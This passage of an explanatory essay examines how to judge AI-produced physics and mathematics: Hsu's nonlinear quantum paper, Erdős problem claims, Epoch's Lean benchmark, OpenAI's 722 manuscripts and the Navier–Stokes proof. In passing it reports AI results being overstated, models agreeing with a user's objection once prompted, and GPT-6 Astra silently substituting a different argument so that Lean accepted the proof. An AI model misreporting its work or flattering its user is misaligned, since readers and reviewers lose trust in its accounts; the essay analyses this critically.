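The known problem with Weinberg's theory involves entanglement, which links the states of distant particles. Nicolas Gisin and Joseph Polchinski pointed it out in the early 1990s. Suppose Alice and Bob share a pair of particles whose spins are always opposite, and the nonlinear rule for Bob's particle depends on the average value of its spin. Before anyone measures, the average is 0 and the nonlinear part has no effect. If Alice measures her particle and finds its spin up, Bob's average immediately becomes −1 and the nonlinear part takes effect. Her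 measurement has changed the rule for his particle faster than light could reach it. Hsu's condition misses this problem because it does not cover measurements on entangled particles.

Lajos Diósi's *Comment on "Relativistic covariance and nonlinear quantum mechanics"* (2026) calls Hsu's central claim incorrect. Diósi calculated that local nonlinear terms do satisfy Hsu's condition, and identified a mistake in Hsu's argument that they would stop satisfying it. Diósi and Oppenheim agree that the condition does not rule out Weinberg's theory, but they describe the theory's conflict with relativity differently. Oppenheim thinks the theory violates relativity, while Diósi thinks its equation respects relativity but allows faster-than-light signals when combined with the usual account of measurement.

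The Gisin–Polchinski argument depends on an assumption about measurement. Fedida and Kent (2026), in *A relativistic gravitisation of quantum theory?*, describe a nonlinear theory in which Alice's measurement affects Bob's local state only after light has had time to travel from her to him. They find that this theory does not allow faster-than-light signals. Whether nonlinearity conflicts with relativity therefore depends partly on how measurements work, which Hsu's condition does not account for.

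#### Hsu's reply

Hsu replied in a comment on Oppenheim's blog post, *We are in the era of Science Slop* (superposer, 2025). He pointed to a nonlinear theory by David Kaplan and Surjeet Rajendran that fails the new condition, although they believe it avoids the earlier objections. Hsu suggested that the condition might be more powerful than Oppenheim thought, and said the question still deserved a closer look using quantum field theory.

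In *AI's First Physics Paper*, the physicist Nirmalya Kajuri agrees that the condition detects nonlocality, but thinks it could still help rule out theories like Kaplan and Rajendran's, where the nonlocality is hard to see. That would make it a useful test of a narrower class of theories. Failing the test would not show that nonlinearity was to blame, since Oppenheim's linear version of the same theory fails too.

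Kajuri also raised a more basic problem. In the 1990s, Torre and Varadarajan showed that evolving quantum fields through arbitrary slices does not generally work in more than two dimensions, even for the simplest field. Hsu answered that their result is about evolution between distant slices, whereas his condition is about very small steps. Kajuri did not know whether some version of the approach could be saved.

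#### What review caught and missed

Journal review seems to have improved the paper. The chapter list for a podcast with Hsu, *Theoretical Physics With Generative AI*, describes the Kaplan–Rajendran theory as a "referee-driven test case". But after review, the paper still claimed more than its condition could show. A linear nonlocal theory would have been a simple control. It also fails the condition, so failure cannot be evidence of nonlinearity.

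The reviewers may not have known how much of the work came from AI. In the paper's acknowledgements, Hsu writes that he used AI models "primarily to check results, format latex, and explore related work". But in a companion article, quoted in his post *Theoretical Physics with Generative AI*, he writes that the main idea came from GPT-5 and that he used several models extensively to do calculations and produce the finished paper.

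Hsu had tried to guard against mistakes by having some models generate each step and others verify it. He told The Decoder that working with AI is like working with a "brilliant but unreliable genius" whose mistakes even experts can miss (*Physicist Steve Hsu publishes research built around a core idea*). Oppenheim missed the mistake in Hsu's paper at first; his original post complained that the paper was unnecessary but accepted its mathematics, and he added the more serious objection later.

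Oppenheim also asked GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the leading models at the time, to review the paper. None of them found the error, but they recognised it once he prompted them. Their agreement is weak evidence that he was right, since a model that tends to agree with its user might also have accepted a bad objection. The argument in his paper is much better evidence, because a physicist can check whether his examples satisfy the condition.

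### Testing formulas against a theory

AI-Descartes, which Cornelio and other researchers published in 2023, fits formulas to data by symbolic regression, then uses a theorem prover to try to derive each one from axioms of the relevant theory. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), the system can prove that a formula follows from the theory, show that it contradicts the theory, or measure how far it is from a formula that does follow. That distance, *ERBench* (2026) explains, lets researchers weigh a formula's fit to the data against its consistency with the theory.

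One test in the preprint *AI Descartes* (2021) was to find a formula for the magnetic moment of a charge q moving at speed v around a circle of radius r. The program's best fit was 0.5022qvr. The correct formula is 0.5qvr, because the charge goes round v/(2πr) times a second, which makes a current of qv/(2πr), and the magnetic moment is this current times the circle's area, πr². The theorem prover could not derive the fitted formula, because 0.5022 is slightly wrong, but it could prove the formula correct for some value of the constant. Of five formulas tested this way, the system proved one exactly as fitted and the other four only in this weaker sense.

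AI-Hilbert, a later system, uses the data and the theory together as it searches for polynomial laws, and produces certificates that the laws follow from the axioms. Cornelio and colleagues acknowledge that both systems work only for certain kinds of problem in the physical sciences. A proof shows only that a formula follows from the axioms. If the axioms are wrong, a correct new law may contradict them, so a failed derivation could mean either a bad formula or a real discovery.

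A theorem prover would probably not have caught the main problem with Hsu's paper either. Oppenheim objected that Hsu had misunderstood what the condition tests, not that the condition failed to follow from the Tomonaga–Schwinger equation. A prover would catch that misunderstanding only if someone asked it to prove that every local nonlinear theory fails the condition.

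## The Erdős problems: whether an AI's answer was new and met the question

Paul Erdős (1913–1996) was a Hungarian mathematician who published more than 1,500 papers and posed many hundreds of problems. In early 2023 Thomas Bloom, a mathematician now at the University of Manchester, began listing them because he found it hard to remember which ones had been solved. He told Quanta Magazine (2026) that he put the list on a website so he could reach it from anywhere, and half expected nobody else to use it. By September 2026 the list had 1,217 problems, 652 of them unsolved.

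The list attracted people who wanted to test AI systems, because an unsolved problem has no answer to copy. But "open" on the site means only that Bloom does not know of a solution. An existing solution can be easy to miss, because Erdős's problems are scattered across many sources and a paper that solves one may never mention him. In their section of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke note that mathematicians have wasted a fair amount of effort on problems that somebody had already solved.

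### Ten solutions already in print

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, the OpenAI executive who later co-wrote the gluon paper, announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions" to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on 11 more. Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. GPT-5 had found existing papers, unknown to Bloom, that solved the problems. Weil deleted the post.

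Sawhney and Sellke describe the work more carefully, listing ten problems for which they found published solutions, one of them only partial, and ten others for which they found partial progress in the literature.

The search was still useful, because anyone who looks up those ten problems now finds the solution instead of trying to solve them again. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the mathematician Terence Tao considers this kind of help the most immediate use of AI in mathematics. Olson (2025) wrote in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check* that the model had simply scraped answers off the internet. That is a little unfair, because the right paper can be hard to find when it uses different terminology or gives the answer only in passing. Google's Gemini, for example, found that an offhand remark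 in a 1981 paper had answered problem 1089 without its author realising it.

### What a new answer adds

A proof copied from a journal is as valid as the original, but it is very weak evidence that the system can prove things, because a system that is good at searching and bad at mathematics could have found it too. If nobody had solved the problem before, the system cannot have copied the whole proof, so a correct answer is much better evidence of reasoning.

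Novelty is therefore necessary for this purpose but not sufficient. Many Erdős problems never attracted much attention and turned out to need only modest effort. A new answer to one of those may be due more to how few people had tried the problem than to the system's ability.

An answer's novelty is also hard to establish, because a search that finds no earlier solution may have missed one. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI work in formal mathematics, sorts AI results on Erdős problems by whether anyone has identified comparable earlier work. Excluding results with significant human involvement, it counts about 60 with no such work identified and about 25 more for which someone identified it only afterwards. So about three in ten of the results that first looked new now have a possible precursor, and that share can only rise as people keep looking.

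A precursor does not prove that the system copied it. The model may have reproduced the argument from a paper in its training data, or it may have found the argument independently, and the proof alone is usually not enough to tell which.

#### The enzyme dispute

A literature search can't find earlier work that was never published. On 23 September 2026, Reuters reported that Anthropic had announced that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. The New York Times reported in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) that a research group in Copenhagen said it had been studying the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude.

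Both accounts could be true. Anthropic said that Claude helped, not that it worked alone, and the group's claim is about the information Claude had. Neither account gives a reason to doubt the enzymes. How much credit Claude deserves depends on what the group shared and when. Claude mostly repeated a discovery if the group's findings already identified the system and what it does, but it may have supplied the important step if they were observations that nobody had managed to explain.

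A dated record of what the group gave Claude, and of what Claude produced before and after, would do much to settle this. Without one, an outsider has to weigh the word of the company behind Claude against that of the scientists, when both benefit from being credited with the discovery. There is a similar dispute about the Navier–Stokes proof, over whether OpenAI used mathematicians' drafts in Codex, its coding tool.

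### Correct answers to the wrong question

In early 2026 Google DeepMind reported a study of 700 problems that Bloom's site listed as open. An AI system screened candidate answers written in ordinary language, and human experts then evaluated the remaining ones. The study's headline figure was 13 problems, or 1.9% of the 700.

*From Solvers to Research* warns against treating 13 out of 700 as the rate at which the system proves open problems. The 13 include problems for which the system found an existing solution, as well as ones it solved itself. The 700 were labelled open on a website, but nobody had separately checked that each was still unsolved. A rate for new proofs would have a smaller numerator and probably a smaller denominator.

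The experts also had to consider whether a correct proof answered the intended question. That can depend on a detail of the wording, as it did with Problem 124, whose easier version an AI system solved in late 2025.

The problem is about sums of powers. Take the bases 3, 4 and 7, and list their powers: 3, 9, 27 and so on, then 4, 16, 64 and so on, then 7, 49, 343 and so on. Can every sufficiently large whole number be written as a sum of entries from this list, with each entry used at most once? The problem asks this for any set of different bases d, all at least 3, for which

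$$\sum_d \frac{1}{d-1} \ge 1.$$

For 3, 4 and 7 the sum is 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6, which is exactly 1.

The easier version also allows the zeroth power of each base. Since 3⁰, 4⁰ and 7⁰ are all 1, this adds three 1s to the list, and they make the problem short. Let x be any entry, and let dᵐ be the first power of d that is at least x. The powers of d below x then add up to

$$1 + d + \cdots + d^{m-1} = \frac{d^m - 1}{d - 1} \ge \frac{x-1}{d-1}.$$

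Adding this up over all the bases gives at least x − 1. Every entry is therefore at most one more than the total of the smaller entries, so no number is skipped. The three 1s make every number up to 3. Including the 3 extends this to 6, the 4 to 10, and the 7 to 17, and the pattern continues forever.

Without the 1s, the smaller entries are only certain to add up to x − 4, and the argument fails. It is impossible to make 1, 2, 5, 6 or 8, and a proof has to show that such gaps eventually stop. (The harder version also requires that the bases have no common factor, since sums of even numbers, for instance, are always even.)

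The AI system solved the version it was given, and a proof checker correctly accepted the proof, but that version takes only a few lines of algebra. Someone who heard only that AI had solved an Erdős problem, with a formally verified proof, would have overestimated the achievement.

### Epoch's fixed test

The research organisation Epoch AI tried to avoid several of these difficulties with a set of 68 problems, described in its *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Bloom chose his favourite unsolved problems, which he considered both significant and difficult. Specialists have paid attention to these problems, so an overlooked solution is less likely than for an obscure problem. Bloom estimated that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre by August 2026.

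A model has to produce a proof or disproof in Lean. The statements of 50 problems came from an existing Google collection. AI wrote the other 18 statements, and Epoch AI was still seeking expert review of them when it published the set. The models had no internet access, but they could consult an offline collection of mathematics papers.

Each model got one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems, or 3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

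Two successes would not normally be enough to separate one model from another. But Epoch AI also made further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, using larger budgets and different setups, and these solved three more problems:

| Problem | Result | Solved in | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproof | 2 of 4 attempts | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproof | 6 of 6 attempts | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proof | 4 of 4 attempts | $154 to $249 |
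| 548 | Proof | 1 of 3 attempts | $363 |
| 571 | Proof | 1 of 3 attempts | $617 |

GPT-6 Astra solved problems 74 and 126 every time, always for less than $300, so its score on the test was probably not a fluke. It is also hard to attribute the other four models' failures on those two problems to bad luck. The solutions to the other three problems all cost more than $300, which suggests that the score depends heavily on the budget.

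The extra attempts and the benchmark run together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each problem solved, and the model failed on most of the other problems between two and five times each. A company that published only the five proofs would leave out these costs and failures and give a very different impression of the model.

Requiring a proof in Lean makes the test stricter than ordinary mathematics. When an OpenAI model resolved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, its proof took 18 pages, but a later formalisation took 1.2 million lines of code, mostly because the proof relied on a deep result that nobody had yet formalised. A model might therefore solve a problem but run out of money before it could write the solution in Lean. The 3% measures solving and formalising together.

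The set will also become less useful as solutions appear. By 29 October 2026, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI (2026). None of the models tested so far could have learned those solutions in training, because the latest training data ended in June. For later models, Epoch AI plans to leave out any problem solved before their training data ended.

### The 722 manuscripts

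OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 was much larger, with 722 manuscripts covering 372 groups of related results. They came from an evaluation in which the company gave an unreleased model roughly 4,000 problems. Most took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

The 372 problems are about 9% of the 4,000. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI claims full solutions for 63% of the 372 and special cases for another 27%. The full solutions would be about 6% of the 4,000.

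This rate is hard to interpret because OpenAI has not published the problems that the model failed to solve, though Andrew Sutherland of MIT thinks it should. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) also reports that several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI had thought of some of the questions, and suggested that the model had generated them. OpenAI did not answer a query about this. If the mathematicians are right, those problems are a weaker test than Erdős's, since a model can generate questions that suit its methods.

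#### Lean proofs and errors

About 42% of the main results came with proofs in Lean, according to OpenAI's repository. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* gives a figure of about a third but doesn't explain the count. OpenAI described the manuscripts as raw research data rather than polished papers, and warned that some of the unformalised results could contain errors.

OpenAI made its first withdrawals within a day of releasing the manuscripts. It withdrew three because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* reports. It also revised 14 others, with changes that ranged from repaired proofs to a corrected citation. Infobae credits outside experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals, but Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math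 problems* relays OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the issues.

Those 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the release, but that figure covers only the problems found in a day and is not an estimate of the total. Sutherland expects that most of the results are correct or fixable and that some of the proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones.

An undetected error does more damage when other results depend on it. The release includes a 62-page proof that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. The proof relies on two other new results from the release, which nobody had confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote. If each of the three independently had a 95% chance of being sound, the whole argument would have about an 86% chance.

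The best-supported result concerns the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which govern how the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis puts all the nontrivial zeros on the line with real part 1/2. The model's 199-page paper proves the weaker claim that none has a real part above 7/8, and extends this to a larger family of functions. The formal statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's definition of the zeta function, so it is easy to judge whether it matches the claim. Leech and colleagues also cite an outsider's replication of the Lean check. The proof of the full Riemann hypothesis in November implies the claim about the zeta function, but not the extension.

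Most of the results have had much less scrutiny. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes running an AI checking tool, OSVerify, on eleven OpenAI preprints about central problems, including the four-dimensional Kakeya conjecture. The tool found a nontrivial mistake in every one. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed, but the main conclusions survived revision. That fits Sutherland's expectation.

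The same notes describe a less successful case from outside OpenAI. A mathematician used GPT-6 Pro to draft a proof of a 2022 conjecture. OSVerify found a major error, which GPT-6 Pro then fixed. ChatGPT and Codex reviewed the new version three times and found no problem, but OSVerify found another error that invalidated the proof again.

Some of the manuscripts are hard for people to check. According to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), one mathematician who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems said that, as a journal editor, he would have put it "straight into the bin". Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile, however, thought the ones he looked at cited other people's work more carefully.

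#### How much of it is new

A correct solution to an open problem may still use mostly familiar ideas. Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, went through 38 of the 372 groups of results and tried to separate new techniques from established tools and new combinations of them. The verdicts are provisional and sometimes mixed. The zeta paper, for instance, describes its contribution as making two existing methods of comparison compatible. Nobody else had managed to prove the result, so it isn't minor, but this description gives a better idea of what the model did.

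How much help the model had is harder to establish. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. But Leech and colleagues found prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the results. A prompt can contain a hint or a whole strategy. Sutherland advises treating the single-prompt claim as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and other people can reproduce the results.

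## The Navier–Stokes proof: a formal check and a paper that differ

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases move. Engineers use them to design aircraft, and forecasters to predict the weather. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly must stay smooth. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute, a US foundation, made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered $1 million for a solution. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased AI model had found a flow that breaks down. The company published a 166-page paper and a proof in Lean. Mathematicians generally accept the theorem, but in at least two places Lean checked a different argument from the one in the paper.

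### What OpenAI claimed

For a fluid of constant density, the equations are

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} + (u\cdot\nabla)u = \nu\,\nabla^2 u - \nabla p + f, \qquad \nabla\cdot u = 0.$$

Here u is the velocity at each point, p the pressure, ν the viscosity and f an outside force, such as stirring. The first equation is Newton's second law, with the acceleration of each small parcel of fluid on the left and the forces on it on the right. The second is the condition that the fluid's volume doesn't change.

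The term (u·∇)u means that the motion feeds back on itself. Feedback can make even a single number x infinite. If dx/dt = x² + 1 and x starts at 0, then x = tan t, which becomes infinite at t = π/2 even though the "force", the constant term, is always 1. In a fluid, the feedback only moves energy from place to place, so the total energy remains limited, but the speed does not have to. A whirl of radius r and speed U has kinetic energy proportional to U²r³, so halving its radius and doubling its speed halves its energy. Viscosity opposes this growth in speed by smoothing the flow.

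Clay's official problem, written by Charles Fefferman, has four statements, and proving any one of them would solve it. According to statements A and B, smooth flows with no outside force stay smooth forever. According to C and D, for some smooth starting flow and some smooth force, no solution stays smooth forever. A and C are about a fluid that fills all of space, while B and D are about one that repeats in a regular pattern.

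OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) claims to prove C and D. The fluid starts at rest and a smooth force sets it moving. A vortex spirals inward and stretches out "like spaghetti". Its centre shrinks and speeds up until the speed becomes infinite in a finite time, with finite energy.

The force remains smooth throughout. Anyone can write down a flow whose speed becomes infinite and use the equation to calculate the force it needs, but that force will usually become infinite too. The hard part is finding a flow in which the acceleration, pressure and viscosity terms grow without limit but cancel so precisely that the remaining force is smooth.

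### Ten thousand agents and their helpers

On 1 September OpenAI heard rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium Problems, and it set its new model to work on all the open ones. It gave different groups of AI agents different versions of each problem, so some tried to prove A or B and others C or D.

OpenAI also tried easier problems. Nearly 100 agents spent about 50 hours on the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, and found a flow that breaks down with no outside force. The company then moved agents from the other Millennium Problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents working at once and finished on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra, an older and weaker model, then took 17 hours to write and verify the Lean version.

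*OpenAI says its AI model has cracked one of Millennium math problems* (Metz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers helped by using Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to others, a role they compared to a bumble bee's. The researchers also switched to a further-trained version of the model partway through. The computing for Navier–Stokes would cost $6 million to $10 million at the prices of OpenAI's best public model, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). The proof is strong evidence of what this system can do with that budget and some steering, but weaker evidence of what the model would do alone, given only a statement of the problem.

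For a few hours, outsiders had only OpenAI's word for the result. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof*, noted that the company had described it to reporters on a call but had not yet published the argument. Once the Lean code was public, anyone with a suitable computer could run it. Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University, told NPR that it compiled as expected and that the community seemed to agree the proof was correct.

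The paper was much less useful. Gómez-Serrano said that it was "not written for humans" and that it did not explain which parts were important and which were routine. James Maynard found it very hard to get any understanding from it. Few people could therefore have noticed if the written argument differed from the Lean code.

### A correct Lean proof from a wrong argument

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, begin with a case simple enough to check by hand. They asked ChatGPT, running GPT-6 Astra, to write an argument in Lean for the theorem that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The argument they supplied was wrong. It factorised the expression as

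$$(x-1)(x+1)^2$$

and claimed that neither factor is negative. At x = 0 the original expression is 1, but this product is −1. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1), which does prove the theorem, because a square is never negative and neither is x + 1 when x ≥ −1.

ChatGPT returned a proof with the correct factorisation, and Lean accepted it. The theorem was true, but the argument ChatGPT was supposed to translate was still wrong.

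The same thing can happen to a correct argument. Bastounis and colleagues also supplied a valid proof that, for any symmetric square table of numbers A, the diagonal entries of A² add up to zero or more. Their proof first changed coordinates so that every entry of A off the diagonal was zero. ChatGPT left this step out and observed that the total is the sum of the squares of all the entries of A. Its proof was shorter and also correct, but compiling it successfully did not check the change of coordinates.

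#### Four derivatives or five

They then compared OpenAI's paper with its Lean code. Lemma 8.6 is about smooth functions F of two variables that repeat with period 1 in each direction and have an average of zero. It solves the equation

$$(\sqrt2-1)\,\frac{\partial\varphi}{\partial y_1}+\frac{\partial\varphi}{\partial y_2}=F$$

for φ, and bounds the size of φ and its derivatives.

The proof splits F into waves, each with a pair of whole numbers k = (k₁, k₂) that count its ripples in the two directions. It solves the equation for each wave by dividing the wave by a fixed multiple of (√2 − 1)k₁ + k₂. This sum is never zero, but it can be very small, such as about −0.029 for k = (12, −5). Dividing by a small number makes the wave larger, and the paper limits this growth to a multiple of 1 + |k|, where |k| is the length of k.

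Taking m derivatives of φ multiplies each wave by up to about |k|^m, and the division costs one more power of |k|. If the derivatives of F up to order m + 4 are bounded, its waves shrink at least as fast as 1/|k|^(m+4). Apart from constants, each wave therefore contributes at most

$$|k|^m\cdot|k|\cdot\frac{1}{|k|^{m+4}}=\frac{1}{|k|^3}.$$

The number of waves with |k| close to R is roughly proportional to R, so together they contribute about 1/R², and these contributions have a finite total. With only three extra derivatives they would contribute about 1/R, and the total would be infinite. Four is therefore enough, and the paper states

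$$\|\varphi\|_m \le C_m\,\|F\|_{m+4},$$

where the subscript gives the highest order of derivative that the measure of size includes. The closest Lean theorem pays for the division first and then uses four more derivatives to make the sum finite, so it needs five:

$$\|\varphi\|_m \le K_m\,\|F\|_{m+5}.$$

The Lean bound is weaker. For a wave with 100 ripples, one more derivative multiplies the size by about 628, which makes the bound hundreds of times looser, apart from the constants. The theorem about fluids still holds because the full Lean proof does not depend on the stronger bound. The paper's calculation of the four-derivative bound also looks right, but Lean did not check it, so a reader who wants to rely on that bound has to check the calculation by hand.

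#### The pressure bound

The other mismatch is in a step towards showing that the flow is unique. Statement C is the claim that no solution stays smooth, so proving it requires uniqueness or something like it. Otherwise, even if one flow breaks down, another with the same starting conditions and force could stay smooth.

The argument takes two solutions and aims to show that the difference between their velocities, w, is zero. It has to limit the effect of the difference between their pressures, π, near the edge of a large ball of radius R. If E is the size of this effect, the paper's bound, multiplied out, is

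$$E \le C\left(\frac{\sqrt{B_R}+B_R^{3/2}}{R}+\frac{B_R^{3/4}}{R^{7/4}}\right),$$

while the bound in the Lean code is

$$E \le C'\left(\frac{(1+\sqrt{B_R})(1+R\,A_R)}{R^2}+\frac{B_R^{3/4}}{R^{7/4}}\right).$$

Here B_R measures the size of w, A_R measures how sharply w varies, and C and C′ are constants. The last term is the same in both bounds, but only the Lean bound depends on A_R. If R = 100 and A_R and B_R are both 1, the bounds are almost the same, about 0.0203 and 0.0205 times their constants. If A_R is 10 instead, the Lean bound rises to about 0.20 times its constant, while the paper's bound stays the same.

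The methods also differ. The paper relies on a theorem from the literature about how certain operators affect the size of a function, while the Lean proof needs only a simpler special case. This approach requires an extra derivative, which is why A_R appears. GPT-6 Astra may have chosen it because it was easier to formalise, which would not mean the original argument was wrong.

Bastounis and colleagues also asked GPT-6 Astra to look for discrepancies in these two passages, which took it three to four minutes each. Their prompts encouraged it to find fault, but that hardly matters here, because the code is public and a specialist can compare the formulas directly. The researchers do not estimate how many other mismatches exist. They think substantial ones are very likely in OpenAI's Euler proof, but they base this on a preliminary look.

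### What the Lean check is worth

If the formal statement is faithful, the Lean proof establishes the theorem, but it does not show that the proof in the 166-page paper is valid. Bastounis and colleagues say they make no claim about whether the written proof is correct. Anders Hansen, who led the team, thinks the Lean code represents a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two distinct proofs. If so, Lean has checked only one of them, and a referee still needs to check the one in the paper.

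Similarly, Flyspeck verified a new version of the proof of the Kepler conjecture, but Hales and his co-authors made clear which version they had formalised. In its repository, OpenAI describes the code as formalising "the results presented in" the paper. That is accurate for the main theorems, but a reader could wrongly take it to include every lemma.

The Lean proof is still some evidence for the paper, because it shows that the paper's theorem is true. It is much weaker evidence that the paper has no errors of the kind an AI system can repair. A typical system revises its Lean code until Lean accepts it, so the code passes about as often when the written step is wrong but replaceable as when it is correct. By the odds rule, a pass then barely changes the odds that the written step is sound. A referee can start with the mismatches between the paper and the Lean proof, since some of them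 may be repairs.

Translating the Lean proof back into English would give a paper closer to what Lean checked. But somebody would then have to check the translation, so this would reduce the problem without removing it.

Statements can be wrong as well as proofs. In spring 2026 a team at Meta reported that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. Bastounis and colleagues quote members of the Lean community who looked at the code. One of them, Jack McCarthy, said the project claimed to have formalised 56% of the target statements in one book, but he could not find any that were accurate. Meta had checked the translations for faithfulness, but mostly with other AI systems. A specialist can compare the main Navier–Stokes statement with Fefferman's, but nobody can quickly do the same for tens of thousands of declarations.

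### Is faithful translation impossible?

Bastounis and colleagues also make a much more general claim, that faithful translation by AI is "harder than any computational problem". They argue for it with an example:

1. A textbook lists polynomials with whole-number coefficients. For one of them, p, it defines n as the smallest natural number for which p(n, x₁, …, x_k) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers.
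2. It then defines r = 1/(n + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.
3. The remark is trivial if n exists. If n does not exist, r means nothing, and a faithful translator should refuse to translate the remark as a true statement.
4. When k is at least 9, no program can decide for every polynomial whether n exists.

The polynomial x₁ + x₂ − n has the solution x₁ = n, x₂ = 0 for every n, so no number fits the definition. But Lean's usual function for finding a smallest element returns 0 when there are no elements, so the code sets n = 0 and r = 1. Lean then accepts that (1 + 1)² = 1 + 2 + 1, and the check doesn't reveal the problem with the definition.

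Step 4 follows from work on Hilbert's tenth problem, which asked for a method to decide whether a polynomial equation has whole-number solutions. The question about n is undecidable even for a machine that could solve the halting problem, which asks whether any given program will eventually stop. More elaborate definitions of the same kind produce questions of any finite level of difficulty, hence the phrase "any computational problem".

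The theorem is sound, but it covers only a translator that always gives an answer, either a faithful translation or a verdict that no translation exists. It does not rule out a translator that sometimes gives no answer, or one that writes "if n exists" and leaves the question open, as a careful person would. People cannot decide every such case either, so the theorem is not evidence that human translators are better. The theorem also concerns the hardest cases in an infinite family, so it gives no estimate of how often translations of ordinary papers go wrong. Evidence about that rate has to come from comparisons like the ones with Lemma 8.6 and the pressure bound.

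### Where the ideas came from

Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working on related equations with Levent Alpöge for about a year. They were trying to extend Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa's method of using the outside force to make a flow break down. Scientific American describes the force as an often-overlooked part of the problem. On 15 August, Buckmaster and Alpöge proved that the Euler equations break down under a smooth force, and on 7 September they released this and two related results, with Lean proofs.

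Buckmaster and Alpöge had used both OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude, and had put all their drafts into Codex. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes Buckmaster's account of his conversations with OpenAI before the announcement. Buckmaster asked whether the model had access to their Codex sessions, and OpenAI told him the model did not look up user data. He writes that when he asked again about training, he got no answer.

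There are several ways their work could have influenced OpenAI's, and the evidence about each is different:

| Possible influence | What OpenAI has said |
|---|---|
| The rumour of a solution | It prompted the effort |
| Reading the drafts or the Codex sessions | Neither researchers nor agents saw the work before its release |
| Training on data from the sessions | First "unlikely" but possible, later ruled out |

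On 8 September OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that "de-identified data" from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. It later said an internal investigation had confirmed that Buckmaster's prompts "could not have influenced the system in any way, including through training", according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*. An investigation can justify a firmer answer, but outsiders need to know what it examined. The dates alone do not settle whether the prompts had any influence, because OpenAI says it had been training the new model since 28 August, almost two weeks after the Euler breakthrough.

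The mathematics also does not settle whether OpenAI's proof drew on the pair's drafts. Howlett (2026), in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, reports that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof follows a similar method to the pair's. Buckmaster thought this suspicious because almost nobody he knew of was working that way. But Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had published the basic approach, OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet, and one group had been asked to prove statement C or D. A system that had never seen the drafts could quite easily have ended up with the same method. OpenAI points out that its Euler result differs from the pair's because it uses no outside force. This is some evidence that OpenAI did not copy the pair's Euler proof, but little evidence about whether it copied their Navier–Stokes proof.

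An outsider can run the Lean code, compare the proofs and check when each was posted, but can't confirm from these what the model was trained on. That would take an independent auditor with access to the training data and the Codex records. OpenAI says it offered to show Buckmaster and Alpöge all of its prompts, which could reveal a hint in a prompt but not one in the training data.

This affects how much of the success belongs to the system, but not whether the theorem is true. Even by OpenAI's account, the rumour helped by suggesting that a solution was within reach and worth spending millions of dollars to find. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) raises the wider question of whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools for unpublished work.

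There was also a dispute about credit. Understanding AI's *OpenAI spent millions to solve this famous math problem* reports that Buckmaster said OpenAI had offered to let him write up the Navier–Stokes result, but without Alpöge as a co-author. The Next Web's *OpenAI's Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* reports that Sébastien Bubeck, who led OpenAI's effort, denied trying to strip Alpöge of credit for his own work and apologised for one remark.

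### How mathematicians responded

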